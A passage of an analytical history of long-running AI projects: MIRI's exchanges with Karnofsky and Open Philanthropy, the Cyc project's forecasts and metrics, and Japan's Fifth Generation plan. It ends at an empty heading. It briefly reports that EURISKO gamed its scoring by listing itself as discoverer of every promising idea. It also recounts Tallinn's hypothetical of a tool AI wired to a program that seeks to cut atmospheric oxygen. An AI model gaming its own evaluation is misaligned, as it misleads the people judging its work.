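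Tallinn also compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He doubted that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply at all, because he found them so vague. He also wondered whether a company like Google or Facebook would soon produce insights that changed people's opinion of what intelligent systems are. Deep learning had roughly this effect within the decade.

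In emails after the call, Karnofsky asked why a powerful AI had to act on the world. He suggested it could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but does not drive your car. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because somebody could connect it to a trivial "master" program that had a measurable goal and needed no intelligence of its own. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the AI for which packets of data to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

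### Six complaints about the organisation

A year later Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). GiveWell would not recommend the institute, and he thought that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating. Some of his objections were to the institute's theory. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the argument that an AGI was friendly, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He thought it equally likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He also complained that the institute ignored the difference between agents and tools like Google Maps. He considered tools much safer and expected them to be the normal form of AI.

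The point about tools has held up the worst. Companies have since turned language models into agents on purpose, usually with a fairly simple program that prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. This is close to Tallinn's master program, but without the harmful goal.

The rest of the post was about the organisation. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, read a draft and generally agreed. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing.

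The first complaint was that the institute argued badly. It wanted to raise awareness of the risks of AI, but Karnofsky had read a very large part of its output without finding a clear response to his objections. Muehlhauser accepted this. He wrote that before his time, a newcomer who wanted the basics had to read either an academic chapter or the *Sequences*, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, which run to more than a million words. The institute now had a plain-language introduction.

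Karnofsky also expected an organisation making such momentous claims to have won more impressive endorsements. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views. He gathered from their talks at the Singularity Summit that they disagreed. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil thought safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. Muehlhauser's long list of recent improvements included no new endorsement.

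Karnofsky then returned to feedback loops. He said the institute had passed up chances to test itself, and that its new strategic plan had no clear measure of success beyond items such as a new website and more papers. Muehlhauser answered that the institute would publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all previous years combined, and that it now issued monthly progress reports and a list of its current research problems. These made its activity easier to follow but didn't give it a way to find out if its theory was wrong, which Karnofsky had asked for.

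Karnofsky's sharpest complaint was that the staff and their supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. He had enjoyed the *Sequences* but did not think they proved anything about their author, any more than good essays on basketball would prove that the essayist could play. He worried that an organisation with this belief could dismiss outsiders who rejected its arguments as less rational, instead of re-examining the arguments, and would tend to hire people who already agreed.

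Muehlhauser's response was more damaging than the complaint. The institute had gone eleven years without a working donor database, a strategic plan or proper bookkeeping, all of which he had found recommended in a beginner's guide to running non-profits. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. A colleague objected that the improvements could not have happened without more money. Muehlhauser replied that many had needed very little (the list of research problems took him 16 hours) and that the real obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality". He had joined as an intern in April 2011 and had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

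A reader who knew several other charities defended the institute. He wrote that small groups of enthusiasts commonly take years to become properly run organisations, and that everyone involved feels stupid afterwards. This fairly answers the charge of unusual incompetence. It also supports Karnofsky's narrower claim, because an institute that made the normal mistakes for the normal length of time was not showing exceptional rationality.

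Karnofsky next raised the gap between the institute's goals and its activities. It sought to build a Friendly AI, or to develop theory that others could use to build one, but most of its time seemed to go into blog posts, rationality training and popular books. The best justification he could think of was that a more rational public would better support the mission. He replied that this strategy would make it even more important to test whether the institute's views came from superior rationality. This period looks more like substitution than any other in the institute's history. The staff described outreach to GiveWell as laying the groundwork for a team that would build a Friendly AI, and such groundwork can continue indefinitely.

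Last, Karnofsky pointed to a theft of $118,803, which he dated to 2009, when the institute's budget was $541,080. He thought that losing more than a fifth of the year's budget suggested a major failure of hiring or of financial controls. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute had not monitored its funds closely enough to notice the theft in time. It had since consolidated its bank accounts, three or four people now checked them regularly, and it had won court judgments for much of the stolen money.

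### Whether the theory would fit the machines

Better bookkeeping could not make the theory relevant. In 2013 Karnofsky, Amodei and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about its relevance, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) later published. Karnofsky asked whether the technical work was likely to directly affect how AI turned out.

Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project in 30 years' time and handing it results that would make its system safe. The builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser added that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI, with a very different architecture from one designed for safety. The two answers are in some tension, since together they imply that the theory would matter if an unusually careful project built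 AGI by a slower method and still finished first.

Steinhardt doubted that safety had to come in at the very beginning. He thought that the more technical research was done on safety, the later builders could add it. Amodei asked whether, if Google built a general vision system using statistical learning that nobody could fully interpret, that system could go into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was happy to include a well-understood learning algorithm that only formed beliefs about the world. He became nervous when a learned component chose actions, and most of all when it decided how the system would modify itself. He said you could reuse pieces of somebody else's AI, but you probably couldn't add friendliness to the whole system afterward.

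They also disagreed about whether ordinary AI research would take up the problem of goals. Steinhardt pointed out that researchers were already teaching programs to infer what a driver wants by watching the driver, and that people would need better methods as they gave AI more complicated tasks. Yudkowsky expected commercial systems to stay well below human levels of abstraction, so that no one would ever need to solve the difficult part for commercial reasons. Commercial systems have since passed that level, and their makers work on how to give them goals.

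### Two grants and the reviews behind them

On 6 September 2016, MIRI announced its largest grant to date, $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky now led (MIRI, 2016). The same day, Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, which explained how he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk (Karnofsky, 2016).

He had long wondered why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that the experts had strong reasons, perhaps the difference between tools and agents, and didn't bother to argue with people who lacked them. As he got to know AI researchers better, he found that no field had the relevant expertise, because the risks combined technical and social questions that did not belong to any branch of computer science. This undercuts his own complaint about the institute's lack of endorsements, since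 that lack was weak evidence against the institute if nobody could give an expert endorsement.

He also became less pessimistic about projects that lacked feedback loops, because reading the history of philanthropy had shown him many people who seemed to have had remarkable foresight mainly through reasoning and reflection. He said he had allowed for the fact that successes are more likely to be remembered, though that is hard to do from reading alone, and he did not claim to be certain. He still thought that feedback loops were powerful and that much of the community around him gave them too little weight.

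The grant was not an endorsement of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff, because more money would pay for more new staff. Four of the five existed as papers. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each paper, as did outside academics, mostly computer science professors. The programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to AI safety. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

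The advisers found most of the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. One exception was a paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. They judged the output as a whole to be about what they would expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Two of the four advisers, Amodei and Steinhardt, had already disputed MIRI's approach in 2013, so this was not a fresh opinion of it. The outside academics, who had no such history, were not much more impressed by the papers.

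MIRI had told Open Philanthropy in advance that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was true, the reviews were only weak evidence against MIRI. But the prediction would also be very convenient for a weak team. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative and went ahead. It noted, however, that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, as one would expect if the work took a long time to appreciate.

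Open Philanthropy turned down the larger option, $1.5 million a year for two years, but felt it could have defended any amount from zero up to that. It gave $500,000 partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment, and partly to recognize that MIRI had described the problem of aligning an AI's values in depth as early as 2001, when very few people paid attention to it. It also wanted to compensate the staff for the time they had spent on the review. It weighed these reasons against MIRI's habit of communicating in ways that made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject.

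The fifth result improved the funder's view of MIRI's work. It concerned "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, such as whether some enormous number is prime. No outside academic reviewed it in 2016, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. A year later Open Philanthropy received a very positive review from a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), this review was a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, which would cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's work had a nontrivial chance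 of being extremely valuable.

Karnofsky had asked for something like this in 2011. Unlike a translation program, logical induction could not be sold, but a highly regarded outsider could recognise it as an achievement, and a much larger grant followed its publication. The episode supports his advice to produce work that others can judge. It is weaker evidence about whether that work will make AI safer, because a reviewer can admire a piece of mathematics without knowing whether anybody will ever need it.

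### The research programme MIRI abandoned

In the same year that it received this grant, MIRI began new research that it mostly kept private. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a very large number of internal values to reduce errors and produces systems that are hard to interpret. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation for powerful AI, one that people could understand and align from the start. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, and by 2020 MIRI was spending more than $7.4 million a year, about 15 times as much as when GiveWell first called.

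In December 2019 MIRI described its progress as steady, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, the executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because they thought the work was moving too slowly to succeed before AGI arrived. They decided it was better to give up and look for something else. Some researchers left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

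Soares did not know whether the fault lay in how the team had carried out the work, in the difficulty of the subject or in the underlying theory. Each answer would hold a different lesson for anyone else who wants to try, but because the research was private, outsiders have little evidence for deciding among them. The 2011 argument left out this drawback of secrecy. Although secrecy may protect people from a dangerous success, it also means that another team could spend three years repeating a failure it never heard about.

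Still, MIRI reported the failure itself, and in the same announcement said it would hold no formal fundraiser that winter and would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid. A team set on calling its work a success would have done neither. Karnofsky's criticism about feedback loops is only partly right here. MIRI was able to conclude that it was on the wrong course, but it did so because its leaders lost hope, and outsiders could not have predicted that from its public work, which MIRI itself called unrepresentative.

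MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced a larger change. Broad public communication and policy change were now MIRI's top priority, although it would keep supporting some technical research. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI began by trying to reach smarter-than-human AI before 2010, and it now campaigns to stop others from building it. MIRI does not present this campaign as a step towards the seed AI, so the campaign does not meet the definition of substitution.

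### Which criticisms held up

The complaints about management were correct, as Muehlhauser's account makes clear. The management problems were also the easiest to fix, but fixing them did not make the research succeed. The programme that failed in 2020 had a strategic plan, a large budget and proper accounts.

Karnofsky and Amodei both suspected that the idea of friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out not to matter. Researchers at several of the largest AI companies, including one that Amodei later co-founded, now work on it under the name of alignment, and Karnofsky withdrew his objection in 2016. Their doubts about the relevance of the theory that MIRI built around the idea were better founded. The theory suited an AI that careful people would design from first principles, but the leading companies built their present systems with deep learning, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisers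 thought the theory least likely to help.

People at MIRI judge the theory more kindly. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee speaking personally called the team behind it a "slam dunk", because the team had produced much good research and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The same employee said that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. That admission is unusually frank, but the praise for the theory team relies on a proxy measure, since a theory can shape how people discuss AI agents without helping anyone build a safe one.

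## Cyc: forty years of writing down common sense

MIRI's research gave outsiders little to test, but the Cyc project had a dated plan, a running program and paying customers. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed to compete with a Japanese state programme. In 1995 the work moved to a new company, Cycorp, which Lenat led until he died in 2023.

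Lenat wanted to give a computer common sense, the knowledge that everybody shares and hardly anybody writes down, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. His staff would enter it by hand until the program had enough of it to understand ordinary English. The program would then learn by reading and talking to people, and when it had caught up with human knowledge, it would run experiments to find out more. Lenat called the hand-entry stage "priming the pump" because he expected the program to gain knowledge by itself afterwards.

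Two earlier programs had led him to this plan. AM, which he wrote for his doctorate in 1976, started from 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, rediscovered prime numbers, and then stopped producing interesting results. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. One of its rules earned a nearly perfect score by listing itself as a discoverer of every promising idea. With a lot of help from Lenat, EURISKO designed the fleets that won a space-battle tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, but it stalled too. Lenat decided that such programs had too little knowledge of the world to keep going. In Wired's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every branch of AI was hitting "the same brick wall", a lack of common sense.

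He also argued for entering the knowledge by hand. Lenat (1995) gave the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers must be relying on what they know about police and demonstrators. Lenat argued that statistics about words could not settle such questions. If he was right, a program could not pick up common sense by reading, because it would already need common sense to understand the text.

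### How Cyc draws a conclusion

One of Lenat's first test passages was "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." Readers assume that Wellington was still alive, and a computer needs somebody to spell out why. Suppose that Cyc's staff have entered five assertions:

1. Napoleon is a person. In CycL, Cyc's formal language, this looks roughly like (isa Napoleon Person).
2. Napoleon died in 1821.
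3. Wellington died in 1852.
4. If a person dies in some year, that person is not alive in any later year.
5. If an event saddens a person, that person is alive in the year of the event or in some later year.

Somebody then asks whether Wellington's death saddened Napoleon. The program infers from assertions 1, 2 and 4 that Napoleon was not alive in any year after 1821. It then supposes that the answer is yes. Napoleon would then have been alive in 1852 or later, by assertions 3 and 5. This contradicts the earlier result, so the answer is no.

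The program can print these steps for anyone to check. Lenat explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat* that formal logic lets a mechanical procedure reach the conclusions a person would draw from the same information. Weizenbaum's standard was whether a program can draw valid conclusions from what people tell it, and by that standard this is a real advance on ELIZA.

Common sense is full of exceptions, so most of Cyc's assertions hold only by default. The program can conclude that a bird can fly, then withdraw the conclusion when told that the bird is a penguin. To handle contradictions, staff sort assertions into contexts, so Cyc can contain both the claim that Dracula is a vampire and the claim that vampires do not exist. Speed was a harder problem, because a general-purpose reasoner was far too slow for a knowledge base of this size. The programmers therefore wrote more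 than 1,000 specialised reasoners, each quick at one kind of question. In 2010 they switched off the most general reasoner because Cyc ran faster without it.

None of this helps when an assertion is missing. If nobody had entered assertion 4, Cyc could not have answered the question about Napoleon, even with a million other facts about him. Gaps are especially costly because most questions need several assertions at once. Suppose that a question needs five, and that the base contains each of them with probability p. If the gaps are independent, then

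chance of an answer = p × p × p × p × p = p⁵.

When the base contains half of what people know, the chance is about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent coverage it is 59 per cent. Lenat could therefore reasonably expect many years with little to show, followed by fairly rapid improvement. But by the same reasoning, he could always blame poor results on the base being too small, however large it had grown.

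### The forecasts

The first published plan, from 1985, was modest. The staff would encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, and then put Cyc to use. They expected the encoding to take 150 person-years. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The staff also found that they had to encode what encyclopedia writers assume readers already know, rather than what the articles contain.

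Lenat's labour estimate was good. By 2017 his team had spent about 2,000 person-years. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), a long and hostile history of the project, puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat also used the 30 million figure in the title of a 2022 memoir. At $100,000 each, 2,000 person-years cost $200 million.

His forecasts of what the labour would achieve were much worse. *CYC: A Midterm Report* (Lenat and Guha, 1990) argued that the project might conclude within five years. According to Liu, Lenat and Guha believed at about this time that they had entered 0.1 per cent of common sense and that the program would need between 10 and 50 per cent before it could learn for itself. Reaching even 10 per cent in five years would have required a hundredfold increase, and the first 0.1 per cent had taken five years.

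| Year of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | A primed pump by about 1995 | In 1995 Cyc could not learn from news articles or hold a conversation |
| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery within about ten years | In 2006 a Cyc system for turning English into CycL produced correct sentences about half the time |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity knows by about 2011 | Cyc had about 15 million assertions in 2015 |
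| 2015 | A pump already 95 per cent primed | In 2023 people still checked every new assertion by hand |

The result for 1995 comes from Whitten's (1996) *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*, a sympathetic source that otherwise described the project much as its staff did. Whitten wrote that some of the team thought asking when Cyc would be complete was like asking when a person would be finished, and that it was better to ask when Cyc would be useful. That question is sensible for a customer but less helpful to somebody who wants to know whether the program will ever learn by itself, because a program can be useful without doing so.

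By 2003 Lenat was giving a similar answer. Joho the Blog's *SXSW Sunday Afternoon* (2003) reported him as saying that the project had gone from priming the pump to being useful, with deductions about oil shipments as an example. The original plan was for learning to come after priming the pump.

### Counting assertions

While the expected date for learning kept slipping, the number of assertions grew from 400,000 in 1995 to over 1.2 million in 2001, 15 million in 2015 and about 30 million by 2022. Lenat used this number in his forecast for 2001 to 2007 and in his account of how close Cyc was to knowing as much as a person. It is a natural proxy for progress in a project whose first stage is data entry, but it has no upper limit and is weak evidence of what the program can do.

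A simple calculation shows the trouble. Suppose that a base contains 10,000 groups of animals, none of which is part of another, and we want the program to know that nothing belongs to two of them, so that no mouse is a moose. One way is to write a separate assertion for every pair of groups:

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000 assertions.

The other way is to write one rule saying that any two of these groups have no members in common. Both versions support the same conclusions about membership, although the first has almost 50 million more assertions. Cyc's staff understood this and preferred general rules, so good work could lower the count. Whitten noted that the knowledge base had sometimes shrunk because they had replaced several assertions with a more general one.

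The totals also depended on who was counting. Lenat's progress report for 1995 gave a million assertions and 100,000 concepts, while Whitten's figures for the same year were 400,000 "significant" assertions and 30,000 terms. Fewer than 30,000 of those assertions were if-then rules, and the rest were simpler statements. In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Cycorp told customers about "tens of millions of rules". If Cycorp was by then calling every assertion a rule, we can't compare its figure directly with Lenat's 1986 estimate of 250,000.

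William Jarrold, a Cycorp employee who built the company's testing system between about 1997 and 2001, objected to this way of measuring progress. In *Using an Ontology to Evaluate a Large Rule Based Ontology* (2003), he complained of a "surprisingly pervasive tendency" to judge such systems by their number of assertions, and compared it to programmers boasting about how many lines of code they have written. He preferred to count the questions a system was known to answer correctly. He called this measure "incredibly crude" because it ignores how important the questions are, but thought it a step in the right direction.

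By March 2001 Jarrold's system was running about 200 tests a night, which took most of the night. The tests repeated questions that Cyc had already answered correctly, to catch any change that broke something, so they could reveal backsliding but not progress. Jarrold also designed "challenge tests" with new problems. Outsiders could have learned far more from scores on a fixed set of such problems, published every year, than they did from the number of assertions.

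The pump itself suggests another measure. If Cyc was becoming better at learning, each new assertion should have needed less and less human work. Liu reports that the project had cost about $60 million by 2002, when it had roughly 1.5 million assertions, so each had cost about $40. The next 28.5 million cost about $140 million, or about $5 each. (The prices in the essay itself, $5 falling to 70 cents, are hard to square with its totals, but they show a similar improvement.)

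The eightfold fall in the cost of an assertion over twenty years is a real gain, but better tools and practice might have produced roughly the same result. A bank's written rules are also easier to encode than what people take for granted about fruit. The prices are only a rough guide because the money paid for programming as well as data entry. But if the program had begun to learn by reading, the cost of the human labor needed to add an assertion should have fallen almost to nothing.

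### Vaughan Pratt's visit

In 1994, when the Cyc project was ten years old, Vaughan Pratt, a professor of computer science at Stanford, went to see it and published a report. He had prepared a long list of questions, some of which are quoted in a student paper, *CYC: Building HAL* (Stoffer, 2000). One told Cyc that Tom was 3 inches taller than Dick and Dick was 2 inches taller than Harry, and asked how much taller Tom was than Harry. Another asked whether Tom could be taller than himself. Anybody with common sense can answer such questions easily.

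Pratt never got to ask them. Hal Finney (2001), in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a message to a mailing list, explains that the questions were obviously far beyond what anyone could expect of the program. Pratt found out instead what some parts of the base contained, and the gaps were odd:

- Cyc had the fact that bread is food, but not that bread isn't a drink, or that food and drink are normally different things.
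- It had the facts that people get hungry without food and can die of starvation, but nothing to connect hunger with starvation.
- It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes.
- It had the fact that the earth has an atmosphere, but not that the sky is blue.

Finney's impression from the report was that everything depended on whether somebody had entered a particular fact. Few of the facts led to interesting conclusions when combined with others. We should expect this from the calculation about gaps, since a knowledge base with many gaps will fail most questions that need several facts.

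One short session is a small sample, and Pratt concluded that he had set his expectations too high. Stoffer thought this was too lenient, because MCC was about to spin Cyc off into a company on the grounds that it was mature. Pratt remained critical and later told Stanford Magazine that Cyc's knowledge and reasoning had not lived up to the claims made for them.

Cyc did better in another outside test. In July 1998 the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of difficult material and asked questions about strategy. The company reported that Cyc had scored higher than all the others put together. Finney saw no conflict with Pratt's findings. In the Pentagon's test, each team first loaded the relevant facts into its system, and Cyc was good at combining facts it had. Pratt had asked about common knowledge that nobody had loaded for the test. The Pentagon's result is good evidence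 that Cyc could reason well, but it doesn't show that Cyc had common sense.

Finney was more troubled by what happened after 1994. He found no sign that the project had invited Pratt or any other outsider back a few years later to see how much Cyc had improved. By 2001 the knowledge base was about three times larger, but he doubted that Cyc would have done much better on Pratt's questions.

Cycorp gave a glimpse of the later system when it used Cyc to generate common-sense questions for testing other AI programs. *Question templates in the CycIC training set* (Davis, 2020) examines what those questions reveal about Cyc. The first template alone produced 247 questions about whether something would probably be damaged when it hit concrete. Davis concluded that Cyc had a huge classification of things and their properties, and "a random collection of inference techniques". Template questions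 may not show the best that Cyc can do, but Cycorp chose to publish these.

### What Cycorp sold

Cycorp survived for decades without taking on debt, which few AI companies of its age have done. Until the mid-2000s, about half of its income came from the American government, including defence and intelligence agencies. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic were among those that asked for its help with preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases.

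Staff entered more than 200,000 assertions about terrorists, groups and attacks into the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008. An analyst could type a question, choose from the fragments of meaning that Cyc suggested, and get an answer with reasons. The Cleveland Clinic used a similar system to find patients for research, for which Cycorp had to add new medical knowledge and a new interface. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". A pericardial window is an opening that surgeons make in the sac around the heart.

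Lenat had some evidence that the clinic needed Cyc's common-sense base. He said in 2019 that the project had required only 120,000 new assertions, about half of 1 per cent of the base, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there. This shows that Cyc reused its general knowledge, but not that the doctors would have got worse answers without it, because a program may use many general assertions to reach an answer that a simpler program could look up directly. Cycorp could have tested this by running the same questions with the common-sense layer removed, or against an ordinary medical database with a good search tool, but it published no such comparison.

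Liu argues that all of Cyc's known commercial uses involved standard methods, much like services from Oracle or IBM, and that nothing suggests its common sense gave it an advantage. The essay quotes an anonymous former employee who suspected that some clients would have done better with a solution built for their field. Another comment described programmers who wrote special code late at night to make a demonstration work, while Lenat believed that Cyc was deriving the answers from general principles. Liu calls these comments unverified rumours, and they should count for little by themselves. If the second is true, Lenat was sincerely mistaken about his own program, and his staff had made it harder for him to find out.

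The essay's case about commercial advantage is also weaker than it sounds, because clients rarely publish what their suppliers do for them. We know only two of Cyc's applications in detail, and the lack of evidence from the others may mean only that the contracts were private.

### The charge of secrecy

Liu blames this lack of evidence on Cycorp. Lenat never released the code of AM or EURISKO, although he admitted in 1984 that he ought to have provided AM's. Cycorp released OpenCyc, a partial version of Cyc, in 2001 and discontinued it in 2017. Most of the tutorials and reference documents disappeared from the company's website between 2014 and 2016. Cycorp did not reply when Liu wrote to ask how big the knowledge base was, who ran the company and whether Cyc had been tested on any public benchmarks.

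Older sources support the main charge. Whitten said in 1995 that the code was neither free nor freely available, and that companies could see inside the system only by becoming sponsors. In 2000, Stoffer complained that secrecy had created distrust among academics. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is friendly to Cyc's approach, suggests that Cyc may have had so little influence on other research because its system was closed.

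The motive is harder to establish. Liu thinks the documents vanished because Cycorp was turning to commercial work, and the dates are consistent with that. Cycorp said it ended OpenCyc because people were confusing that fragment with the whole of Cyc. The secrecy was also not complete, since Jarrold was able to publish a detailed account of how Cycorp tested Cyc. A company may have good reasons to protect its code, but it can do so and still let outsiders ask the program questions.

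Even people who liked the idea of Cyc found it hard to assess. In a 2015 article that Liu quotes, Davis and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks, wrote that outsiders had great difficulty determining what the project had accomplished. Davis later wrote that Cyc would improve its standing if its makers demonstrated that it excelled at one task of their choice.

### The case for the experiment

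Finney's message was part of an argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought Cyc was probably far from capturing most of common sense but much further along than any rival. If it succeeded, Hanson said, other AI researchers should have to explain why they had not been helping. Finney replied that nobody can know beforehand which approach will work, so it makes sense for researchers to try several. That is also a good defence of Cyc. In 1984 nobody had tried to write down common sense on this scale, and computers were much too small for today's language models, so there were good reasons to try.

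Other people also used what the team learned. Ramanathan Guha, who helped to lead the project until 1994 and later worked at Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways to represent context and organise hierarchies, had touched most people's lives. He is not a neutral judge, but these techniques are useful by-products.

Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat that anything worth calling AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world, but he treated how to encode that knowledge as a separate question. Lenat's answer, that people would have to put it in by hand, has fared badly. Language models now routinely work out who feared violence and who advocated it. Lenat was right that programs would need common sense to handle such sentences, but the models learned it from the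 statistics of text.

Lenat made a different case in his last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). He and Marcus argued that language models produce plausible answers that may not be correct, whereas Cyc can give the full chain of reasoning behind an answer and the source of each fact in it. They thought that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine the two approaches. Developers do now connect language models to calculators, databases and proof checkers, which supports the idea of combining learned and formal methods. But a proof checker doesn't need a hand-made collection of everyday facts, such as facts about food and drink. That collection was the most expensive part of Cyc, and the case for it is still weaker than the case for any other part.

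### Substitution or an honest dead end

Lenat set out to build a program that would learn for itself by reading. He stated this goal early and kept it for forty years, so Cyc is easier to judge than a project that keeps revising its aims. Cycorp built a very large collection of logical statements, with over a thousand specialised programs for drawing conclusions from them. Its clients used the system mainly to search and combine data.

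Entering statements by hand was always the first stage of the plan, so for many years the staff were doing what they had said they would do, and this was not substitution. The commercial work did not change that. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go, which implies that he saw the other half as a way to pay for that work. At a 2018 meeting of expert-systems veterans, Cycorp's speaker said the company was effectively an expert-systems business.

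The case for substitution rests on what Lenat said when he called the first stage complete. In 2015 he described the pump as 95 per cent primed. A year later he told MIT Technology Review that the commercial launch was partly due to "the doneness of Cyc", and that most of what remained to be entered was specialist knowledge. Under the original plan, the pump would be primed when the program could learn by reading, which Cyc still could not do. Lenat was now judging the stage by what the knowledge base contained. According to a later Cycorp account, the plan had always allowed ten years each for building the base, for language and for discovery. Even on that timetable, Cyc should have been making discoveries by 2014.

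Lenat never called the project a dead end. In a paper that appeared less than a month before he died, he and Marcus still laid out a path to a trustworthy general AI. Cyc's hand-made assertions were supposed to enable it to understand English, but according to Liu, Lenat and Marcus rated the chatbots of 2023 as often better at this and hoped that neural networks could translate English into CycL.

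## Two state programmes with ten-year plans

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the ten-year Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 and set up an institute in Tokyo, ICOT, to carry it out. The project prompted the founding of MCC, where Cyc began. The work ended in March 1993, a year later than planned. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

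The European Union's Human Brain Project also had a ten-year plan, and ran from 1 October 2013 to 30 September 2023. Its planners expected it to cost about €1 billion, but it cost about €600 million, of which the EU paid about €400 million. It aimed mainly to simulate the brain, with AI among its other aims, so it is less direct evidence about AI projects than the Japanese programme. Outsiders reacted to the two differently. Foreign experts admired the Japanese plan and their governments started their own programmes in response, whereas European neuroscientists publicly attacked the Human Brain Project nine months after it began.

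### What the Japanese planners promised

A committee of Japanese engineers and professors spent two years deciding what computers the 1990s would need. JIPDEC, a non-profit centre that worked with the government and industry, published the committee's conclusions in *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). The committee wanted people with no training to be able to talk to a computer in everyday language, or show it pictures and documents. The computer would draw on a store of knowledge to understand what they said or showed it, and its ability to learn, associate and infer would be "just like ours". It would also translate automatically between several languages and write its own programs from a description of what the user wanted. The committee hoped for all this in about ten years, and expected it to help with low productivity on farms,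 the energy shortage and the cost of an ageing population.

A fuller plan followed in 1982, with about 27 projects, most of which had numerical targets. Gaines reviewed them in 1984 in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*. The translation system was to handle 100,000 words with 90 per cent accuracy, leave the rest to human translators, and cost at most 30 per cent as much as human translation. A typewriter that took dictation was to recognise 10,000 words. A program was to play the board game Go at the level of a strong amateur. The central machine was to perform between 100 million and 1,000 million logical inferences a second.

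Gaines, a computer scientist working in Canada, thought that several of these targets were not very demanding. His evidence was that a Japanese team had already reported recognising speech from a vocabulary of nearly 2,000 words with 93 per cent accuracy, and that an American program for configuring computers used about 2,500 rules, a quarter of what the Japanese wanted for answering questions. These systems worked in narrow settings, though, and the plan called for general-purpose ones, so a fivefold increase in vocabulary would be harder to achieve than it sounds.

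### What ICOT built

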